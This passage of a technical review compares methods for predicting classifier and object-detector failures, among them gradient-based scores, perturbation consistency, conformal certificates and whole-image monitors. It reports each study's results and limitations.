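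Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed GradNorm, which uses the parameter gradient instead of the input gradient. It measures how strongly the gradient would push the weights to bring the network's output closer to equal probability for every class. They reasoned that this gradient should be larger on familiar images, because the network is usually more confident about them.

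Their best version uses only the weights of the last layer, where the gradient has a simple form. Let h be the list of features entering that layer and p the list of class probabilities. With C classes and a uniform target, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight connecting feature j to class k is (p_k − 1/C) × h_j. Adding up the absolute values over all the weights gives

GradNorm = (sum of |h_j|) × (sum of |p_k − 1/C|).

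The first factor is the size of the features, and the second is the distance of the output from uniform, which is another measure of confidence. With two classes and features whose absolute values sum to 20, the product is 20 × 0.8 = 16 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 20 × 0.2 = 4 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

The direction of the effect depends on the target. When Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as the target instead, familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, and the two groups overlapped much more. The claim that unusual inputs have large gradients is therefore incomplete unless the function being differentiated is specified.

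Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on an ImageNet classifier, using four collections of photographs from other categories as the unusual images. Its average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.826 for ODIN and 0.793 for softmax confidence. The useful information was mostly at the output end of the network. GradNorm's AUROC fell to 0.811 with the gradients of all the weights, and to 0.764 with those of only the first block of layers.

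In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested whether GradNorm needs the gradient by comparing it with its two factors. On six pairings of small image datasets, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906, while the output factor alone, which requires no gradient, reached 0.935.

The output factor scored 0.816 on ImageNet, below GradNorm's 0.864. But multiplying the size of the features by the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits) gave 0.879, also without a gradient. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works because it combines information from the features and the output. Their experiments concern parameter gradients, so they don't rule out useful information in the input gradient.

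Geometric gradient analysis does use input gradients, but compares their directions instead of their lengths. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, compute it as follows:

1. For each class in turn, compute the input gradient of the loss as if that class were correct, and keep only the signs of its entries.
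2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
3. Summarise the similarities in ten statistics, such as their mean and spread, and pass these to an outlier detector trained only on correctly classified training images.

On a typical clean image, the gradients for all the classes except the predicted one point in similar directions, and the predicted class's gradient points the opposite way. Part of this pattern follows from the mathematics of cross-entropy. Before taking signs, the sum of the gradients weighted by their class probabilities is exactly zero, so the predicted class's gradient must oppose the weighted average of the others on any input. How closely the other gradients align varies between inputs, and Schwinn and colleagues found that they align less on unusual and attacked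 images.

They also tried using only the predicted class's gradient, checking whether it behaved as it would near a minimum of the loss. This partly separated correct from incorrect predictions on handwritten digits but didn't work well on CIFAR-10.

The full method had a much larger advantage over softmax confidence and ODIN on attacks than on unusual images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 92.6% of images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated steps to raise the loss. Softmax confidence and ODIN flagged none. The method also flagged 84.2% of photographs of house numbers, which the network was not trained on, compared with 77.2% for confidence and 83.6% for ODIN.

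Schwinn and colleagues' method, which uses gradient directions, had an overall AUROC of 0.963 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.827 for confidence. The 0.963 combines results on adversarial attacks, noise, rotated images and images of house numbers. Schwinn and colleagues call these cases untrustworthy, but they don't include ordinary mistakes on unaltered images. The figure is therefore not evidence that gradient directions predict such mistakes.

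*GAIA* (2023) uses the derivatives of a class score with respect to the network's internal features, which are also used to draw heat maps that explain predictions. Many of these derivatives are zero for familiar images, and fewer are zero for unfamiliar ones. One version of GAIA scores an image by the share of derivatives that are not zero. Another checks each channel for an unusual average derivative. A channel is a group of features that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

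With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the first version accepted fewer unfamiliar images than earlier methods did. The share fell by 23 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 45 points on CIFAR-100. The second version improved on GradNorm by 17 points on ImageNet. These gains are large, but the best version differed between datasets.

The same experiments also show that a gradient score can transfer poorly between datasets. GradNorm clearly beat softmax confidence on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 its AUROC was only 0.714, compared with 0.895 for confidence. An engineer would need to validate such a score on the network and data in question, and test separately whether it predicts failures.

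### Consistency under six mild image changes

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested failure prediction directly. They applied six mild changes to each image:

- a rotation of 2 degrees
- a 10% increase in brightness
- a 10% increase in contrast
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1
- a slight blur
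- JPEG compression at quality 75

They then computed label stability, the share of the six altered images that keep the original prediction, and confidence deviation, the average absolute change in the top probability. The consistency score is the average of label stability and 1 minus the confidence deviation. If five of the six labels stay the same and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.94)/2 = 0.887.

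Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on photographs and medical images. Most of the networks were "frozen", meaning they kept their internal weights from ImageNet training and only a new last layer was trained on the target data. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones on unaltered test images.

| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
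|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen frozen architectures on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Consistency did worse than confidence in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.073. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The difference was only 0.016 for networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, so the results from frozen networks may overstate the disadvantage. But consistency did better than confidence in only three of those 42 evaluations.

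A second warning sign with a lower AUROC could still be useful if it caught different errors. Kalita and Singh looked at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, which a confidence monitor would normally accept. Each evaluation had about 600 of these predictions, and about 15 were wrong. Label stability did no better than chance at finding these errors, with an AUROC of 0.508. The consistency score reached 0.692, but the logit margin reached 0.773. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used confidence and the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

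Averaging the network's confidence over several shifted and mirrored versions of an image was a better use of the extra computation than counting label changes. It gave an AUROC of 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence, but made no difference on the thirteen frozen architectures. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging can improve the confidence estimate itself, whereas counting label changes adds a noisier measure of the same thing.

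Consistency became less informative as Kalita and Singh strengthened all six image changes, with its AUROC falling from 0.903 to 0.755. The size of a change in pixels was also a poor predictor of its effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression altered the pixels about half as much as brightening did, but it changed 21.7% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening.

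### Why label changes mostly repeat the margin

Kalita and Singh explain these results with an inequality. Let the displacement be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. As in the earlier bound based on the Jacobian, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 times the displacement's length. Therefore, if the label flips,

margin ≤ √2 × length of the displacement.

If the displacement has length 3, a prediction with a margin above 4.24 can't flip, but one with a smaller margin may, depending on which direction the logits move.

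The original output already contains the margin, so only the displacement can add new information. Kalita and Singh give a condition under which it adds none. If, among inputs with the same logits, the displacements have the same distribution whether the prediction is right or wrong, then no score that combines the logits with label stability and confidence deviation can have a higher AUROC than the best possible score based on the logits alone.

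The theorem holds because label stability and confidence deviation are both calculated from the logits and displacements. If the displacements add no information about correctness once the logits are known, neither do these two measures. But the theorem compares consistency with the best predictor of correctness based on the logits, which may not be softmax confidence. Consistency could still predict correctness better than confidence does on some network whose probabilities summarize its logits poorly.

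To check the condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin and tested whether, within each group, wrong predictions had larger displacements than right ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance, and it exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Wrong predictions flipped more often mainly because their margins were smaller, since the network's logits moved by about the same amount on right and wrong predictions.

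This test matches images on their margins rather than on all their logits, so it checks the condition only approximately. But adding consistency to confidence also yields only tiny gains, and together the two results are strong evidence that consistency is mostly redundant on clean images.

### A certificate that needs only the margin

The inequality also provides a way to identify predictions that are unlikely to flip. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from the ranks of earlier measurements:

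1. Collect a set of calibration images, which don't need labels. Apply the six changes to each one, and multiply the length of its largest displacement by √2. Call the result R.
2. Choose the highest acceptable probability β that the method certifies an image whose label then flips.
3. With n calibration images, let m be (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. Set the threshold to the m-th smallest value of R. If m is larger than n, certify nothing.
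4. Certify a new image if its margin is above the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration images and β = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. If the method certifies an image and its label flips under one of the six changes, then by the inequality the image's R is at least as large as its margin, and so above the threshold. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance that it ranks above the 951st is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

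Exchangeability means that shuffling the calibration images and the new image would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but an image from a new camera or hospital may not be exchangeable with the calibration images, so the guarantee can fail under distribution shift. The guarantee also covers only the six changes, while the formal certificates cover every small perturbation.

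The observed flip rates were far below the guarantee in all 84 evaluations. With β = 0.05, the method certified 23.2% of images on average, and 0.02% of images were both certified and flipped. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method certified less than 1%, and none of their labels flipped.

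The guarantee is weaker than it may appear because the 5% limit applies to the share of all images that are both certified and unstable, rather than the share of certified images that are unstable. If only 1.2% of images receive a certificate, the limit would hold even if all of them were unstable.

Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. Once the threshold is set, however, the method uses only the margin, and any threshold on the margin would select confident predictions, which are more often right. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that measuring displacement helps to identify errors. The certificate does add a guarantee about flips, which takes little compute.

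### When sensitivity adds information

Sensitivity adds information beyond confidence when right and wrong predictions with the same logits respond differently to a change in the input. Kalita and Singh found this under noise when they tested the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 on 19 kinds of corruption. The consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's on the four kinds of noise, about 0.04 lower on blur, and similar or lower on weather effects and digital distortions.

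On noisy images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring was the most useful of the six changes, and alone gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label is more likely to change if it depends on the noise than if it depends on the object. Across the 19 corruptions, adding consistency to confidence tended to help more when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

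The benefit of consistency depended on knowing the kind of corruption in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a statistical model to combine consistency with confidence. Consistency improved the model's AUROC by 0.13 on average when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise, by 0.067 when it included only other kinds of noise and other corruptions, and by 0.002 when it included no noise. On blur, the same approach lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

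The simple consistency score needs no labels, so someone who knows that a camera produces noisy images could use it without training a combined model. But people can't choose a score this way for a monitor that has to handle unknown conditions. Over all 19 corruptions, consistency had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.835 for softmax confidence.

The other exception was adversarial images, which Kalita and Singh made by using PGD to change each pixel value by at most 2/255. The consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. Because 0.37 is below 0.5, confidence was usually higher on the attacked images. In a mixture of clean and attacked images, consistency also separated correct from incorrect predictions better than softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.32.

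With a stronger attack of up to 8/255, the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images fell to 0.73 for consistency and 0.02 for confidence. Confidence was higher on the attacked image in about 98% of pairs. Flagging unusually high confidence would therefore have detected this attack better than flagging inconsistency did, but it would be useless for detecting ordinary errors. Against the weaker 2/255 attack, measuring how far the network's internal features moved under the six changes worked better than either output score, with an AUROC of 0.91.

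These attacks were not designed to evade the monitor. Kalita and Singh also designed attacks to keep the wrong label stable under the six changes. At a limit of 4/255, the version with the most weight on stability reduced the consistency score's AUROC for detecting attacked images to 0.09. But it changed the network's prediction on only 6% of images, compared with 98% for an attack with no weight on stability. They tested only one type of adaptive attack on four networks, so a better attack might avoid this trade-off.

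Consistency was less useful for detecting images from unfamiliar sources. It had an AUROC of 0.841 on house numbers and 0.844 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.890 and 0.853 for softmax confidence. A variant that used only the noise change reached 0.910 on house numbers, but Kalita and Singh had not predicted this result, and it didn't hold on CIFAR-100.

They also tested whether average consistency on clean images could rank whole networks, which the larger comparisons had left open. Across 13 networks, accuracy on clean images had a rank correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on corrupted images. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between consistency and accuracy on corrupted images was only 0.08. This is direct evidence that consistency added little to clean accuracy as a predictor, although a test of 13 networks on artificial corruptions can't establish whether the same is true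 for other shifts.

### Stable but wrong medical predictions

Kalita and Singh found many stable errors on OCTMNIST, a collection of small retinal scans labeled as normal or as one of three kinds of disease. A frozen ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but it gave an average of 91.3% of the altered images the same label it gave the originals. A monitor that trusted stable predictions would have accepted many errors.

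A network trained only on retinal scans also made many stable errors, so unsuitable features learned from ordinary photographs are probably not the whole explanation. This network was right on 75.3% of the scans, with an average label stability of 95.3%. Retraining all the weights of the ImageNet network gave a similar accuracy of 74.2% and narrowed the gap between accuracy and stability, but did not close it.

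The mix of classes explained part of the problem. Scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training set but 25% of the test set. The frozen network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other predictions. A small change to the image doesn't affect a network's tendency to choose classes that were common in training.

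Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding ln(test share/training share) to each class's logit. This raises the logit for drusen by ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14 and lowers the logit for normal retinas, which made up 47.2% of the training scans, by 0.64. Across all the networks in this experiment, drusen recognition rose from 14% to 53%, and the gap between accuracy and average consistency shrank from 26.4 to 16.2 percentage points. The correction requires knowing the mix of classes the network will see in use, and estimating that mix from unlabelled scans reduced the gap less.

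They then deliberately produced the same kind of error on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the training data while keeping the test set balanced. The network recognised only 9% of birds and cats, yet its label stability on them was 0.82, compared with 0.87 when it had trained on all the photographs. Removing training data made the network much less accurate on these classes without making it much less stable.

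This experiment identifies one cause of stable errors, but there are probably others. On retinal scans with the same mix of classes as the training data, the frozen networks still had a gap of about 10 to 13 points. Networks that rely on misleading associations, as in the tests on faces and chest X-rays, can also give stable wrong answers.

### Finding sensitive regions of an image

Gradients can also show testers where to alter an image. *Sensitive Region-based Metamorphic Testing Framework using Explainable AI* (Torikoshi, Nishi and Takahashi, 2023) uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the areas that most influence a prediction. For each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of a class's probability with respect to the map's values. It then adds the maps together, weighted by those averages.

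One study took 999 ImageNet photographs that a VGG16 classifier had classified correctly and altered one patch of 10 by 10 pixels at a time, by inverting its colours, blacking it out, changing its brightness, blurring it or adding noise. Altering random patches caused errors in 5.48% of tests. Altering the patches that Grad-CAM marked as most important for the predicted class caused errors in 10.37%, or 1.89 times as many.

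This lets a tester find the same number of failures with about half as many altered images. The result doesn't show that gradients can identify which unaltered images a network will get wrong, because Torikoshi and colleagues started only with correct predictions and compared regions within images rather than one image with another.

### Language and robot-control models

For a language model, a small input change might be a typing error or a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose comparing the effect of such changes with the model's uncertainty. Their score is

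average change in the output probabilities − λ × entropy of the original output,

where λ sets the weight on uncertainty. With λ = 1, an average change of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.1 give a score of 0.2. This indicates that the output is less stable than the model's confidence would suggest. With an entropy of 0.5, the score is −0.2, because the model is already unsure.

This is a sensible way to look for information beyond confidence, but a confidently wrong answer that stays the same under every paraphrase gets a score near zero. The theory also has a gap, because Hiremath and Hiremath bound the error under the worst small change, then replace the largest change in the output with the average change. The average can be smaller, so the result may not be an upper bound.

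Many robot-control models output continuous movements without probabilities, so they have no softmax confidence to use as a warning. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They made four copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, gave the original and the copies the same input, and measured how much the proposed movements differed.

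The tests used simulations that moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance. In one set of tasks with moved objects, the robot succeeded 43.8% of the time. Disagreement between the five versions predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.943 for disagreement between movements randomly sampled from the unaltered model. In another set, the robot succeeded 21.0% of the time, and the AUROCs were 0.640 and 0.484, respectively.

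Lee and Har report that their method had the highest average AUROC of those they tested, but they changed the model's weights rather than its camera image or instructions. Their results support using disagreement between similar models as a warning, but don't show whether sensitivity to the input would work as well.

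## Tests on object detectors

An object detector produces thousands of candidate boxes and then discards almost all of them, so it has no single output whose sensitivity can be measured. YOLOv8, for example, divides a 640×640-pixel image into grids of 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 cells and produces one candidate box per cell, 8,400 in total. Each box has four coordinates and 80 class scores, so the full Jacobian has about 870 billion entries.

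In tests so far, detectors have tended to be more accurate on datasets where their bounding boxes are more stable. But most detector monitors don't measure input sensitivity, and monitors that score reported boxes can't warn of an object the detector has missed.

### One person and two candidate boxes

Suppose a small image shows one person, with two candidate boxes, A and B, around them. Both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels. A's left edge is at pixel 10 and B's is at pixel 12, so they overlap enough for non-maximum suppression to keep only the one with the higher score. The confidence threshold is 0.7. Each step of dimming lowers A's score by 0.03 and B's by 0.01 without changing either box's coordinates.

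| Steps of dimming | Score of A | Score of B | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 | A, left edge at 10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | B, left edge at 12 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.70 | B, left edge at 12 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.69 | Nothing |

The measured sensitivity depends on which output the engineer differentiates. A's score is three times as sensitive as B's, and the coordinates of both boxes have a derivative of zero. The left edge of the reported box has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but it jumps by two pixels when B's score overtakes A's. The number of reported boxes stays at one and then drops to zero.

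The score of the reported box can be misleading. In the original image that box is A, and its score would fall below 0.7 after 3.3 steps. But the detector keeps finding the person until step 8, because B replaces A.

After step 9, further dimming changes nothing in the final list, so a measure based on that list would show perfect stability. A tester who knows where the person is can still look up the best score among the candidates there, which is 0.69. A monitor in use doesn't have that location, and A and B are two of thousands of low-scoring candidates. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that a missed object may not leave any candidate box.

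Tests also need to examine the pixels outside a box. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) cites a finding that replacing one part of an image can occasionally make a detector miss an object in another part.

A useful definition of sensitivity for detectors needs three measurements: how much the scores of the candidates around an object change, how far the reported box moves, and how often objects enter or leave the final list. Verification work sets similar requirements. For example, *VerifIoU* (2024) requires a runway detector to keep a tight box around the runway under plausible disturbances.

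### Box stability and accuracy

LiDAR detectors find obstacles in a point cloud, a set of 3D points that the sensor produces by measuring distances with laser pulses. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) found that a 2 cm shift in the point cloud changed the dimensions of the detected obstacles by about five times as much, with every detector tested and almost every kind of disturbance. This ratio measures input sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether detectors with a higher ratio miss more objects.

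Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, tested whether box stability can show which of two camera-based detectors is better on an image. Their score takes three steps:

1. Make nine altered copies of the image, using mild changes in brightness, contrast, blur, noise and colour that leave every object in place.
2. Run the detector on each copy. For each box in one copy, find the box in another copy that overlaps it most, and record their intersection over union, or zero if it is below 0.5.
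3. Add up these overlaps and divide by the number of boxes that the detector finds in the original image at a lower confidence threshold. Average the result over all 72 ordered pairs of copies.

A detector that finds nothing scores zero, whereas a simple consistency measure would give it the maximum score. But it also scores zero on an empty road, where finding nothing is correct. If the detector draws no box around an object even at the lower threshold, that object doesn't affect the score.

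Manoharan and colleagues compared two detectors on 1,000 street images from KITTI, a driving dataset. For each image, they checked whether the detector with the higher stability score also had the higher F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of objects found. The same detector had the higher score on both measures in 166 of 178 images, or 93%.

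They left out the other 822 images because the detectors differed by no more than 0.15 on one of the scores. So an image didn't count as an error if one detector was much better but the stability scores barely differed. They chose the 0.15 limit by a rule that took into account which disagreements remained. The 93% figure shows that large differences in stability usually pointed to the better detector, but such differences were uncommon.

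In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied one detector in many environments. They set a random share of its internal features to zero instead of perturbing the image. They matched the boxes from the normal and perturbed runs and averaged their overlap across a whole dataset.

Yang and colleagues used this average to predict the detector's mean average precision on vehicles. They fitted a straight line to altered versions of nine datasets, tested it on a tenth, and repeated this for each of the ten. The typical error was 2.25 points, compared with 4.46 for the best predictor based on confidence. The advantage was small for pedestrians, with errors of 3.29 and 3.42 points. When they replaced the detector's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a confidence predictor did better,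 with an error of 3.44 points against 4.69.

These results support using stability to find environments where a detector does badly. They give less support for using it on single images, where Yang and colleagues found only a weak correlation. The method may also fail in the worst environments, because when mean average precision is only 1 or 2%, the detector misses so many objects that few boxes remain to compare.

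*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's performance without labels. It uses the candidate boxes that exist before non-maximum suppression, including those the detector would normally discard.

### Sensitive layers as detectors of unusual objects

Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, use sensitivity to decide whether a detected object is unlike the training data. They want the network's internal features to be sensitive, within limits. If d is a distance and f(x) is the list of features for input x, they look for features that satisfy

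L₁ × d(x, x*) ≤ d(f(x), f(x*)) ≤ L₂ × d(x, x*)

for any two inputs x and x*. The upper limit L₂ is an ordinary Lipschitz constant. The lower limit L₁ prevents different inputs from having the same features. The score with gradient (3, 4) from the first section has no such lower limit, because it doesn't change when the input moves in the direction (4, −3). A monitor that receives only this score can't distinguish inputs along that line, however unusual some of them are.

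Earlier research suggested that layers with residual connections preserve differences between inputs. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output. Other research found that batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages from the training data, produces abnormally large values on unfamiliar data. Wilson and colleagues therefore chose the layers that combine the two, of which ResNet-50 has four. Their method works as follows:

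1. Take a trained detector and leave its weights unchanged.
2. Make an altered copy of each training image by moving every pixel value a fixed amount in the direction that raises the detector's loss.
3. For each detected object, cut out the features inside its box from the four layers and join them into one list.
4. Train a small network to tell the lists from clean images apart from those from altered images.
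5. In use, apply the small network to every detected object and treat a high score as a sign that the object is unusual.

The input gradient is therefore needed only to make the altered training images. The monitor doesn't measure sensitivity when it is running.

Wilson and colleagues report FPR95, which they define as the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. If familiar objects are the positive cases, as is usual, FPR95 is the share of unusual objects that the monitor accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

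SAFE was tested on two detectors, one trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) and the other on driving scenes (BDD100K). The unusual objects came from two other photograph collections, from which the benchmark's designers had removed the classes the detectors were trained on. The table compares SAFE with VOS, a method that retrains the detector using artificial unusual features.

| Familiar data | Unusual data | FPR95, VOS | FPR95, SAFE | AUROC, VOS | AUROC, SAFE |
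|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 48.3% | 17.7% | 0.876 | 0.944 |
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 47.8% | 36.3% | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 27.2% | 14.0% | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 36.6% | 21.7% | 0.891 | 0.939 |

The choice of layers mattered a great deal. With a ResNet-50 detector and OpenImages, the four chosen layers gave an FPR95 of 20.1%, compared with 26.7% for all 60 layers and 66.1% for 16 layers drawn at random from those not chosen. This is good evidence that the chosen layers contain useful information, but weaker evidence that sensitivity is the reason, because Wilson and colleagues inferred sensitivity from the layers' design and didn't measure it.

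The SAFE test also covers only failures on objects from classes the detector doesn't know, not mistakes on familiar classes. Because SAFE examines only the boxes that the detector reports, it can't flag a pedestrian the detector has missed.

### False alarms when unusual objects are rare

An FPR95 of 17.7% means that the monitor catches 82.3% of unusual objects while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones. How useful its alarms are depends on how common unusual objects are. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 detections. Out of a million detections:

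- 1,000 are unusual, and the monitor flags 823 of them.
- 999,000 are familiar, and the monitor flags 49,950 of them.

Only 823 of the 50,773 alarms (1.6%) are real. If unusual objects were the positive cases instead, the monitor would catch 95% of them and flag 17.7% of familiar objects, and about 0.5% of alarms would be real.

A detector that reports 20 boxes per frame would average one false alarm per frame at the 5% rate. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 familiar object in 1,200 while still catching 82.3% of the unusual ones. Requiring an alarm in several consecutive frames might help, but the same harmless object could trigger a false alarm in all of them.

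AUROC and FPR95 don't reveal this problem, because neither depends on how common unusual objects are. A monitor with many false alarms might still help choose which recordings people should review, but it would be hard to use as a trigger for emergency braking.

### Judging single boxes by parameter gradients

In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues predict whether a reported box is correct. They compute the training loss as if the box were the correct answer, then measure how strongly that loss would change the network's weights. This parameter gradient doesn't measure input sensitivity, but the method shows how to calculate a gradient for a single box.

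The difficulty is deciding which candidates to compare with the supposed correct answer. Suppose the box to judge is A from the earlier example:

- If the loss compares A with every candidate in the image, it treats a correctly detected second person as an error. The gradient then partly reflects that person.
- If the loss compares A only with itself, the error in its position is zero, and so is that part of the gradient.

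Riedlinger and colleagues therefore keep the candidates that non-maximum suppression would discard in favour of A. These candidates have the same class as A, a high enough score and enough overlap with A. In the example, they would keep B, whose left edge is two pixels from A's, so the gradient is no longer zero.

They summarise the gradients by statistics such as their mean, spread and length, and train a separate model to use these statistics to predict whether the box is correct. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct boxes from false ones with the YOLOv3 detector. The "output-based methods" are 30 runs with some features randomly switched off, five separately trained detectors, and statistics of the candidate boxes.

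| Information used | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.965 |
| All class probabilities | 0.938 | 0.829 | 0.971 |
| Parameter gradients | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| All output-based methods | 0.977 | 0.911 | 0.986 |
| All output-based methods and parameter gradients | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.987 |

Gradients were clearly better than confidence, but adding them to the combined output-based methods raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.005. They were more useful for predicting how well a box overlaps the true one, where they raised the share of variation the combined model explained on Pascal VOC from 69.4% to 72.3%.

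The advantage of gradients over confidence also depended on the detector. With Cascade R-CNN, the strongest one tested, confidence had an AUROC of 0.941 on COCO and gradients had 0.940.

A small gain in AUROC can still matter at a particular threshold. When Riedlinger and colleagues allowed a detector to miss about 100 of the 1,152 pedestrians in their KITTI test data, the full combination produced about 250 fewer false detections than confidence did, and the gradients accounted for about 100 of that reduction. The benefit shrank when they allowed more than 200 misses.

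The method can recover the detection of a pedestrian whose box has a low score, but it doesn't create new boxes. Riedlinger and colleagues didn't test it on unusual objects, which they list as a limitation.

In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Using Geometric Gradient Analysis to detect Out of Distribution Data for YOLO*, Oakley (2022) tried input gradients on a YOLO detector that finds robots and balls in robot football matches. Oakley ran the detector on 524 photographs of American football, baseball and figure skating, none of which contained a robot or a ball. It reported a robot or a ball in 64 of them.

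Oakley then applied geometric gradient analysis, the comparison of gradient directions described in the previous section, to those 64 images. The gradient similarities didn't differ from those on familiar images. Oakley considered 64 images too few to train the monitor and left the question unanswered.

The number of classes may also have been a problem, because two classes give only one pair of gradients to compare, while ten give 45. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the method.

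Another result in the thesis shows why missed objects are a problem for any such analysis. The detector found robots or balls in 107 ordinary images of robot football, but it found none in any image after Oakley added noise, so there were no boxes left whose gradients Oakley could compare.

### Monitors for missed objects

Three monitors from 2026 avoid this problem by examining the whole image or scene instead of the reported boxes. None measures input sensitivity, but they are useful comparisons because a sensitivity monitor would have to improve on them to be worth using.

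*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the features of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general image network trained without labels. Yatbaz and colleagues track simple statistics of a LiDAR detector's features over several frames. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) uses the features from one image to estimate how well a detector works under the current conditions.

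| Monitor | Test data | What counts as a failure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 2,693 COCO photographs | The detector misses at least one person in the image | AUROC 0.929 |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | 6,019 LiDAR frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset | The detector misses at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car | AUROC 0.704 |
| Becker and colleagues | 85,800 versions of 1,650 COCO photographs | No failure label for single images; the target is average performance under each condition | Average error in the precision-recall curve of 0.054, against 0.128 for a fixed guess |

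Zimmermann and colleagues trained a network to bring the detector's features and DINO's features close together when the detector had found everyone in an image, and to separate them when it had missed someone. Their monitor rejects an image when the difference between the two exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images on which the detector had found everyone.

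Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images, compared with 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor doesn't find the people the detector missed, so another system or a human has to handle the rejected images.

Part of this improvement may come from rejecting crowded images. If a detector finds each person with probability 0.643, independently of the others, it misses at least one person in 36% of images with one person and 83% of images with four. A monitor could therefore do better than chance at this task just by estimating how many people are in the image.

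Standard OOD scores did little better than chance on the same photographs, with AUROCs from 0.525 to 0.543, so OOD detection was again a poor substitute for failure prediction.

The new monitor was less effective under distribution shift. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over weather and five kinds of image such as cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. On sketches alone, two of the OOD scores did better than the monitor. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues give a figure of 85% for new kinds of images as well, but their results don't support it.

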